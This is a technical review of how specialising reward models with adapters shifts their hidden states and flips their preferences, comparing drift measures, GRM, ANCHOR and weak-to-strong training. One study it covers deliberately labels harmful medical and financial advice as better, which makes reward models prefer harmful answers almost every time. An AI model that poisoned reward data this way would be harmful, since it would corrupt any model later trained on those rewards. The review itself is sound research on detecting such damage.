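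Broadening the general stage helped. When the general model had also trained on WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM pairs, Normal training lowered its GPT-4-LLM accuracy from 96.8% to 78.5%. Cheng and colleagues also recommend adding a small text-prediction loss on the preferred responses during specialisation, but their final results give little support for this. On the helpful and harmless sets, the loss never added more than 0.4 points, and the Normal model's GPT-4-LLM accuracy fell further, to 30.1%.

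Very light training can leave a reward model's general judgments almost unchanged. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) further trained a Llama-2 reward model on small sets of mathematics or code pairs, and no RewardBench category moved by more than 1.3 points. Neither study reports preference flips or compares hidden states before and after training.

The closest recent replication is *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026). They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for two Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 1,000 pairs from a single field (medicine or finance), with the harmful advice labelled as better. As a control, they trained another adapter on medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was preferred. They tested all the models on 799 new pairs of sound and harmful advice in eight fields, and on 800 pairs of answers to open-ended questions.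 These are the results for the Llama model.

| | Starting model | Politeness | Harmful medical | Harmful financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers harmful answer, advice pairs | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Prefers harmful answer, open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Average margin for sound advice | 37.1 | 3.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Angle between the two final hidden states | 27.6° | 4.0° | 3.5° | 4.0° |
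| RewardBench 2, overall | 83.8% | – | 78.5% | 79.0% |

The angle between the final hidden states of the sound and harmful responses is an internal measure that tracked changed preferences poorly. It shrank by about the same amount in the politeness and medical adapters, although one flipped 9.5% of the advice pairs and the other 87.6%. The smaller angle showed that margins had collapsed, but not which ones had changed sign.

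The overall RewardBench 2 score also understated the change. It fell by about five points, which seems tolerable, yet the model now prefers harmful advice almost every time. The category scores were more informative. In the medical adapter, safety fell by 11.0 points and precise instruction following by 11.9, while focus fell by only 1.2. Without RewardBench 2 scores for the politeness adapter, though, it's hard to say how much of the decline came from the harmful labels.

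No developer would reverse the labels on purpose, so the politeness adapter is the better guide to ordinary specialisation. It still flipped nearly one in ten judgments that had been correct by wide margins. The politer answers tended to be longer and less specific, which may explain some of these flips. Puri and Prakash also used the LoRA variant that divides alpha by $\sqrt r$. With alpha at 64, this multiplies $BA$ by 11.3 instead of 2, so the default scaling might do less damage at the same learning rate.

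They trained the reward head in full, but it rotated by less than half a degree. In the Qwen model, a rotation that small could change a typical margin by only about 0.2, while the average margin moved by more than 23, so nearly all the flips must have come from changes in the hidden states. The head might move much further with a higher learning rate or more training steps than the 63 they used.

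Two of the Llama runs were also repeated with full fine-tuning. On medical pairs, the two harmful models had almost the same margin (5.36 with LoRA and 5.38 with full fine-tuning), but full fine-tuning flipped more of the advice pairs overall (92.6% against 87.6%). With the politeness data, it flipped 19.4%, about twice as many as LoRA. These are single runs, but they are direct evidence that LoRA can preserve a reward model's preferences somewhat better than full fine-tuning.

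### How *RL's Razor* compared predictors of forgetting

Showing that a measure works takes many more adapters than the handful that can show it fails. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides a good template for such a test, although it studies policies, which produce outputs, and not reward models. It investigates why reinforcement learning made language models forget less than supervised training did, and looks for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both.

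The experiment used a tiny image network so that enough runs were feasible. The network was first trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. It was then trained only to tell odd digits from even ones, and tested to see how much worse it had become at recognising clothes. Any odd digit counted as a correct answer for an odd image, so there were many ways to get the new task right. The runs varied in training method, learning rate, schedule and length, and checkpoints from the middle of training were also kept, which gave about 500 models per method.

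For each candidate measure, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting and reported $R^2$, the share of the variation that the curve explains.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model to trained model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model to starting model | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
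| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L2 weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |

KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved, here on inputs from the *new* task. It predicted forgetting clearly better than the weight and activation measures, which still explained between a third and three fifths of the variation. Activations did worse partly because each training method had its own curve, so the same movement in activations could accompany different amounts of forgetting. A developer who always trains adapters the same way might find activations more useful than they were here.

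Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether keeping KL divergence low reduces forgetting. They calculated which correct labels would keep it as low as possible and trained models on those labels. These models forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning.

In 3-billion-parameter language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. The experiment also compared hidden states on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. At similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training. Internal similarity was higher for the method that forgot less, but a comparison of two methods can't show how well similarity predicts forgetting in individual models.

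The study's main weakness as a template is that $R^2$ measures how well a curve fits the runs used to draw it. Later work on other tasks found weaker relationships. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with six models in each comparison.

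*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. It proves that a small KL divergence on the old task limits forgetting, but a small divergence on the new task does so only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. This agrees with Wu's finding that drift predicted forgetting when measured on the language being forgotten.

A reward model has no output probabilities for text, but it does assign each pair a Bradley-Terry probability. With $p=\sigma(m)$ before adaptation and $p'=\sigma(m')$ after, the KL divergence for the pair is

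$$p\log\frac{p}{p'}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p'}.$$

The divergence needs no labels, but it measures changes in confidence more than flipped preferences. Halving the mitochondria margin from 2.15 to 1.075 gives a divergence of 0.071 without changing the preference. Moving a near-tie from 0.05 to −0.05 flips the preference but gives a divergence of only 0.00125.

### A validation study for adapters

A comparable study for specialised reward models could go as follows.

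1. **Train many adapters from one general reward model.** Four domains, three ranks, four learning rates and three seeds make 144. Some settings should be aggressive enough to do obvious damage, because otherwise there will be no failures to detect. A second set with the head frozen would show how much the head contributes.
2. **Compute every internal measure on the same general inputs.** The layers, token positions and formulas should be fixed in advance. Twelve measures at 33 layers and two token positions make 792 candidates, and a few of those will look good by luck.
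3. **Count flips on other general pairs.** These should come from different prompts, with results for each category.
4. **Predict flips in a domain left out of the fitting.** Fit the relationship between the measure and the flip rate on three domains, predict the fourth, and repeat for each domain. A random split would put nearly identical adapters on both sides. Checkpoints from the same run must stay together for the same reason.
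5. **Compare the predictions with those from cheaper measures.** Training loss and the size of the update are the obvious ones.

A higher learning rate tends to increase both drift and preference flips, so a useful measure should also identify which adapters have more flips among those trained at the same rate.

I would also compare CKA with simply counting preference flips on 200 unlabelled general pairs. If the true flip rate is 5%, this count will usually give an estimate within about three percentage points of it. CKA is worth the extra work only if it improves on that estimate or finds damage that those 200 pairs miss.

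A developer will eventually want a yes-or-no rule for whether an adapter has failed. The study should define failure before anyone sees the results, for instance as more than 5% of general pairs flipping or a loss of more than three points in any category. It should choose the rule's threshold on three domains and apply it unchanged to the fourth. It should report the share of failures that the rule misses and the share of sound adapters that it flags.

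Suppose 24 of the 144 adapters fail, and the rule flags 18 of them along with 12 of the 120 sound ones. It misses 25% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. If only 40 in 1,000 adapters fail in ordinary use, the same rule would flag 30 of them, miss 10 and raise 96 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct. Among the adapters it didn't flag, 1.1% would be failures, compared with 4% of all adapters.

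That could still be a good trade, since a false alarm leads to one extra benchmark run, while a miss may corrupt any model later trained with the reward model. But 24 failures are too few to establish that a rule is safe. Even if the rule caught all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 12%, and the uncertainty is greater still because the failures come from only four domains and one starting model.

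## Reward-model experiments that varied drift and measured preferences

A direct way to test whether preserving hidden states preserves preferences is to train several reward models whose hidden states may move by different amounts, then compare their judgments. Two studies come close to this. Both are conversion experiments, so they measure transfer to unfamiliar pairs, not forgetting, but they test whether staying close to a starting model protects general judgment.

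### GRM: no drift, free drift and a penalty

Yang and colleagues compared three versions of gemma-2B-it. The frozen version's hidden states did not drift, while the plain version's could move freely through a rank-32 LoRA adapter. The third version, called GRM (generalizable reward model), adds a penalty to the LoRA training.

GRM keeps the chat model's text output layer alongside the new reward head, and both read the same hidden states. The loss is

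$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi(y^+\mid x)$ is the probability that the text output layer gives the preferred response, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is normally 0.01. The penalty is small as long as the states are still good for predicting text, even if they have moved far from those of the starting model.

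The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, the training source, and on two outside tests, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. MT-Bench here consists of human judgments about chat answers.

| Training pairs | Test | Frozen | Plain LoRA | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | 62.2% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| | HHH-Alignment | 68.8% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| | MT-Bench | 67.6% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
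| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.9% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| | HHH-Alignment | 68.6% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| | MT-Bench | 68.2% | 69.1% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8% | 72.1% | 73.2% |
| | HHH-Alignment | 66.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| | MT-Bench | 69.5% | 71.2% | 73.4% |

On HHH-Alignment, the effect of freezing the model depended on the amount of training data. The frozen model scored 3.7 points higher than plain LoRA with 8,000 pairs, but 7.0 points lower with 400,000. The extra data hardly helped the frozen model, because its head could only reweight features that the chat model already had. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harm from distorted features fades once there is enough data to learn better ones.

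The frozen model's 3.7-point lead on HHH-Alignment is weak evidence that it is better, though. The lead amounts to about eight of the test's 221 comparisons, and the same two models practically tied on MT-Bench. LoRA's advantage with 400,000 pairs is larger and appears on all three tests.

GRM scored highest in every row, but not necessarily because of its penalty, since GRM and the frozen model had a nonlinear head while plain LoRA had a linear one. When GRM and plain LoRA both had a linear head, GRM still had the higher RewardBench average, with 69.5% versus 64.5% on 40,000 pairs and 71.5% versus 68.2% on 400,000. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the gain on 40,000 pairs was 10.1 points.

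The penalty also trains the model on preferred responses, which might teach it about preferences as well as preserving what it knew. Yang and colleagues tested this by computing the text loss on web pages, papers and books instead. With 40,000 preference pairs, this version scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, halfway between plain LoRA and ordinary GRM. With 400,000 it scored 79.2%, nearly as much as GRM. Since that text contains no preference labels, a good part of the benefit probably comes from keeping the hidden states useful for language.

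On both outside tests, GRM did worse with $\lambda$ at 0 or 0.1 than with values in between, so more preservation wasn't always better. The kind of penalty also mattered. One version of the penalty trained the text output layer to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. With a linear head and 40,000 pairs, it lowered gemma's RewardBench average from 64.5% to 61.7%, mainly because accuracy on reasoning fell by 13.6 points.

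GRM's better judgments also helped when its scores were used to train language models. Yang and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning, using either GRM or the plain reward model, and had a GPT-4-class judge compare their answers to 100 prompts. The models trained with GRM won 68% of the comparisons and lost 27% when the reward models used gemma, and won 73% and lost 21% when they used Mistral.

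But only the frozen model's drift is known. Yang and colleagues did not measure CKA or any other similarity for the other two models, so GRM's states may have moved less than plain LoRA's, or they may have moved no less but in a better direction.

### How too little movement can also cause errors

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for why a frozen model sometimes transfers better. On ten image-recognition tasks, they compared training only a new head with training the whole network. Training the whole network was slightly more accurate on familiar images (85% against 83%) but much less accurate on unfamiliar ones (59% against 66%).

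They traced the loss to the head and the features changing together. Training changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data, and the head adjusts to the new ones. The features of other inputs change less, so the head no longer suits them.

A small example shows how this can flip a preference. Suppose every response has two properties, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct reward is $x_1+x_2$. The language model computes one feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, with $b_1=b_2=1$, and the head multiplies it by $v$. All the training responses have $x_2=0$.

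If the feature is frozen, training gives $v=1$ and the reward is right for every response. If $v$ starts at 0 and gradient descent, in very small steps on squared error, also updates the feature, training stops when $v\,b_1=1$, with $v$ at about 0.79 and $b_1$ at about 1.27. The gradient for $b_2$ is always zero, so $b_2$ is still 1 and the reward gives $x_2$ only 79% of its proper weight. A preferred response with 0.9 less of $x_1$ and 1 more of $x_2$ than the rejected one should win by 0.1, but it loses by 0.11.

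In this example, responses that have only the second property would show no representation drift. The mistake comes from changing $b_1$ without changing $b_2$ to match. Low drift on general text is therefore not reassuring if the head has adjusted to larger drift on medical text.

In the linear networks that Kumar and colleagues analyse, stopping full training early doesn't fix poor performance on unfamiliar inputs, because the model never passes through a state that does well on them. In their image experiments, training the head alone first and then the whole model beat ordinary full training by 10 points on unfamiliar images and 1 point on familiar ones, and changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

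Specialisation starts with a trained head, so this should affect it less than it affects conversion. The heads of the two Skywork models that Puri and Prakash specialised barely changed, which is consistent with that expectation.

### ANCHOR: a penalty on movement itself

Le and colleagues measured similarity as well as accuracy. Their method, ANCHOR, directly penalises changes in hidden states. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from human or other reference labels, then labels new pairs for a larger model. The small model stands in for a supervisor less capable than the system being trained.

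The experiments used three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, the small teacher was trained on half of the training pairs and then labeled the other half. One Llama and one Qwen student, each with 8 billion parameters, learned from those labels through rank-16 LoRA adapters. Each student was tested on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category, which gave 24 transfers to unfamiliar datasets.

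Let $q$ be the teacher's probability that one response is better and $p$ the student's. The loss for a pair is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)+\lambda\,(D_a+D_b),\qquad D=\frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t-h_t^0\|^2.$$

$D$ compares the student's final-layer states $h_t$ with the original chat model's states $h_t^0$ at the $T$ response tokens, and $d$ is the number of hidden dimensions. $D_a$ and $D_b$ are the values of $D$ for the two responses. Unlike CKA, $D$ counts a rotation as movement. It also penalises movement at right angles to the reward head, which can't affect the reward while that head stays the same.

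Compared with plain LoRA training, ANCHOR improved 17 of the 24 transfers and worsened seven. The average gain was 0.9 points, and almost half of the total gain came from two transfers, both by the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. Le and colleagues used that student for most of their detailed tests, so those tests cover a case where ANCHOR worked unusually well.

ANCHOR helped slightly more on the student's own dataset, by 1.1 points on average, and improved or matched plain training for all 12 students. This suggests that the penalty does more than protect transfer. It may also stop the student from learning the teacher's mistakes, which would improve accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar pairs.

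ANCHOR also helped when the model chose among several responses. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses 48.9% of the time with ANCHOR and 45.2% without it.

### The closest model was not the best

Le and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and compared it with other ways of limiting change. The table gives results for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, in percentage points above the teacher on each dataset. The weight penalty, L2-SP, penalises distance from the starting weights. Early stopping uses validation pairs from HelpSteer3. The two kinds of penalty have different units, so their strengths aren't comparable.

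| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA, rank 16 | +1.71 | +1.46 | +4.80 |
| Hidden-state penalty, 0.01 | +2.58 | +5.25 | +6.33 |
| Hidden-state penalty, 0.001 | +2.69 | +7.10 | +6.69 |
| Hidden-state penalty, 0.0001 | +3.57 | +8.19 | +7.93 |
| Weight penalty, 0.001 | +2.30 | +5.63 | +7.33 |
| Weight penalty, 0.0001 | +2.69 | +4.16 | +9.03 |
| Weight penalty, 0.00001 | +2.26 | +6.16 | +7.58 |
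| Early stopping | +2.47 | +3.80 | +6.26 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +1.49 | +2.86 | +6.14 |

They also plotted each layer's CKA and CCA distances from the original chat model on inputs from the test datasets. Most of the drift was in the middle and final layers, and ANCHOR generally reduced it. The strongest penalty kept the model closest to the original, but the weakest gave the highest accuracy on all three datasets. Plain LoRA generally drifted further than ANCHOR and was less accurate.

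Anyone choosing among the ANCHOR models by CKA would therefore have picked the worst of the three. This is unsurprising because conversion requires some movement. Le and colleagues do not calculate how well distance predicts accuracy across models.

The weakest penalty, with $\lambda$ at 0.0001, also looks too small to explain the 6.7-point gain in accuracy on Anthropic Helpful that came with it. In the Llama reward model that Puri and Prakash studied, which has the same architecture as this student, a final hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and a length of about 146. If every response state moved by that much, $D$ would be about 5.2, and the penalty for both responses would be about 0.001, while the preference loss starts near 0.693. The states in ANCHOR's penalty may be much longer, its code may scale the penalty differently from the formula, or something other than the penalty may have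 caused part of the gain.

We also can't tell from the reported error margins how much of the gain is noise. Le and colleagues averaged accuracy over three seeds, but about 40% of the 216 standard deviations in their main accuracy table are exactly 0.72 or 0.77 points, and none exceeds 0.77. Three random seeds would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Penalising the weights worked nearly as well as penalising the hidden states. Averaged over the two unfamiliar datasets, students trained with the three weight penalties scored 6.5 to 6.9 points above the teacher. Those trained with hidden-state penalties scored 5.8 points above it with the strongest penalty, 6.9 with the middle one and 8.1 with the weakest. How much the student could change seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the penalty applied to weights or hidden states.

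Le and colleagues found a less consistent effect when they changed which layers they penalised. Penalising the layers halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, instead of the last layer, raised accuracy on UltraFeedback by 0.3 points but lowered it on Anthropic Helpful by 3.8 points.

Training less, through either early stopping or a lower rank, improved both transfers for the Llama student but worsened both for the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3. For Qwen, halving the rank lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on Anthropic Helpful and 3.5 on UltraFeedback.

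### Probes on the adapted states

CKA doesn't measure whether the states that ANCHOR preserved are useful for judging responses, so Le and colleagues also trained linear probes on them. They froze the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, trained each probe with HelpSteer3's original labels instead of the teacher's, and tested it on all three helpfulness datasets. The table compares the probes with the students' reward heads.

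| Tested on | Plain LoRA: probe | Plain LoRA: head | ANCHOR: probe | ANCHOR: head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 71.07% | 75.74% | 75.19% | 77.60% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 55.06% | 54.42% | 59.95% | 61.15% |
| UltraFeedback | 69.33% | 68.69% | 70.25% | 71.82% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the probe was 4.9 points more accurate with ANCHOR than without it. Better labels for the head hardly helped the plain model, whose probe beat its head by only 0.6 points. The plain model's poor transfer therefore probably came in part from the hidden states that LoRA learned, not just from a head trained on the teacher's mistakes.

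The probe scores on HelpSteer3 are oddly low. Despite better labels, the plain model's probe scored 4.7 points below its head, which shouldn't happen if the head is linear and the probe is well trained. The probe may have had too little training or used different hidden states from the head. The models can still be compared, since every student got the same kind of probe, but the exact scores are less trustworthy.

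These probes were trained only on HelpSteer3, so they test whether a direction that works there also works on other datasets. A low score on Anthropic Helpful doesn't rule out that the states contain its preferences, because a probe trained on Anthropic Helpful pairs might have scored much higher on the same states.

### Shrinking the adapter update

Le and colleagues also ran a test without a penalty, in which they multiplied the plain LoRA students' adapter updates by 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 after training. They call this weight interpolation because it moves the weights back along a straight line toward the starting model. Multiplying an update by 0.25 cuts all its norms to a quarter without changing its direction, so the scaled adapter is much safer as measured by its norm.

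The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 fell from 4.80 points above the teacher on UltraFeedback to 15.39 points below it.

| Share of the update kept | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| 75% | 75.4% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 56.8% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| 25% | 52.0% | 52.7% | 48.5% |

With only a quarter of the update left, the model scored close to chance on every dataset. The Qwen student scored about as badly, between 49.7% and 53.7%. Removing a quarter of the update slightly improved both transfers in Llama, but the gain soon disappeared as more was removed.

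The most likely explanation is a mismatch between the head and the states. The head learned to read the fully adapted states, and shrinking the update returned the states towards a chat model that this head had never fitted. As a rough approximation, let $d_0$ be the difference between the two responses' states in the chat model, $\delta$ the change that the full adapter makes to that difference, and $s$ the share of the update kept. The margin is then

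$$m(s)=w\cdot d_0+s\,(w\cdot\delta).$$

Suppose $w\cdot d_0$ is −0.6 and $w\cdot\delta$ is 1.0. The full adapter gives a margin of 0.4, and three quarters of it gives 0.15. Half gives −0.1, so the preference flips. The adapter compensated for the first term during training, but the first term outweighs the update once the update shrinks enough. This would also explain why accuracy held up at 75% of the full update and collapsed by 50%.

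The frozen models in the GRM study support this explanation. With a suitable head, an unchanged chat model reached 62% to 64% on held-out pairs, so chat models contain usable preference information. The GRM study used different models and data, but the quarter-strength Llama model probably contained some of this information too.

Le and colleagues describe scaling the LoRA update but not what they did with the head. If they also moved the head back towards its random starting weights, those weights could have added to the drop in accuracy. The network's nonlinearity may also matter, because a feature that depends on updates in two layers could shrink to a sixteenth of its strength when each update shrinks to a quarter. Fitting a new head to each shrunken model would help separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered to the low sixties or better, the shrunken model still contained the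 information and the old head couldn't use it.

Interpolation can work well when the starting model already does the task. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) mixes the weights of image classifiers before and after fine-tuning, and some mixtures perform better than both originals. Specialising a general reward model is closer to this case. Scaling both the adapter and the change in the head back to zero restores the starting reward model and its preferences. Some mixtures in between could still perform badly, so each would need testing on general pairs.

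### Failures that less drift did not fix

The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, whose failure to transfer was described earlier, is the clearest case in which preserving hidden states did not keep a reward model accurate outside its training data. Preserving them more seems to have made transfer worse.

| Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 59.4% |
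| Plain LoRA | 59.4% |
| ANCHOR, penalty 0.0001 | 56.8% |
| ANCHOR, penalty 0.01 | 54.3% |
| ANCHOR on middle layers, penalty 0.0001 | 55.4% |
| Trained on original labels | 58.4% |
| SEAM | 67.6% |

Training on HelpSteer3's original labels didn't help on Anthropic Helpful either. SEAM, a competing method that labels the training pairs differently, did far better there. In SEAM, the large chat model writes reasons for judging the responses, and the small model makes the final choice. But SEAM's student scored only 64.2% on HelpSteer3, against 76.1% for ANCHOR. HelpSteer3's preferences therefore seem to be a poor guide to Anthropic Helpful's, and holding the hidden states in place can't change that.

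The two datasets differ in many ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and prompts average 565 and 162 tokens, respectively. HelpSteer3's preferences are graded and come from several annotators, while Anthropic Helpful's are simple choices between two responses. Le and colleagues acknowledge that, because all these things change together, they can't tell how much of any failure comes from representation drift.

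To separate the effect of weak labels from other causes, they compared the student in each transfer with two models of the same size trained on original labels, one from the source dataset and one from the target. For Llama going from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on the target scored 72.6%, the one trained on the source 61.0% and the plain student 54.4%. The student therefore fell 18.2 points short of the target-trained model. Of that gap, 11.7 points remained with original source labels, and weak labels accounted for the other 6.6.

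The shortfall with original labels averaged 5.22 points over all 24 transfers. Weak labels added 1.15 points under plain training and 0.23 with ANCHOR. Most of the shortfall therefore did not come from the weak labels that ANCHOR was meant to handle.

Drift may still have caused some of the 5.22-point gap. The models trained on original labels apparently had no hidden-state penalty, so their representations could also have moved in unhelpful ways. Training these models with ANCHOR would show how much of the gap came from drift and how much from datasets that reward different things.

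### The order of drift and flips in specialised models

Puri and Prakash's work bears more directly on forgetting because they started from existing reward models. They examined the models partway through training, when the hidden states had already changed but most preferences had not. They did not use a penalty to limit drift.

After 10 of 63 training steps, the adapter trained on harmful medical advice had reduced the Llama model's average margin for sound advice from 37.1 to 8.3, but the model preferred the harmful answer on only 8.1% of test pairs. The remaining steps changed the average margin less than half as much, to −2.6, but raised the share of pairs on which the model preferred the harmful answer to 87.6%. The financial adapter showed the same pattern, with the harmful answer preferred on 3.3% of pairs after 10 steps.

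The flips were delayed because early training removed most of the margin between the two rewards without reversing their order. Later training then needed only a small further change to flip most pairs. A straight line relating drift to flips would therefore fit badly, and a developer who calibrated a drift threshold on lightly trained adapters could judge longer training to be much safer than it is. The fall in average margin, which can be computed from the rewards alone, would have given a warning by step 10.

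The angle between the final states of the sound and harmful answers was an even poorer indicator of preferences in Qwen than in Llama, where it had shrunk about equally in the politeness and medical adapters. In Qwen, it shrank from 31.3° to 8.0° in the politeness adapter and to 11.8° in the medical one. The politeness adapter lost more of the separation but preferred harmful advice on only 7.3% of pairs, against 91.5% for the medical adapter.

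The size of the measured effect also depended on which tokens Puri and Prakash used. In the Llama model's medical adapter, the angle fell by about 24° at the token where the head computes the reward, but by less than 7° when they averaged the states over the whole response.

The difference that mattered was a small shift along the head's direction. In Llama, the average state of a harmful response was about 5.5 units further along that direction in the medical adapter than in the politeness adapter, while the average state of a sound response differed by less than 0.2 units. The shift was less than 4% of the states' length of about 146 units, but it was enough to make the medical adapter score harmful responses higher than sound ones on average.
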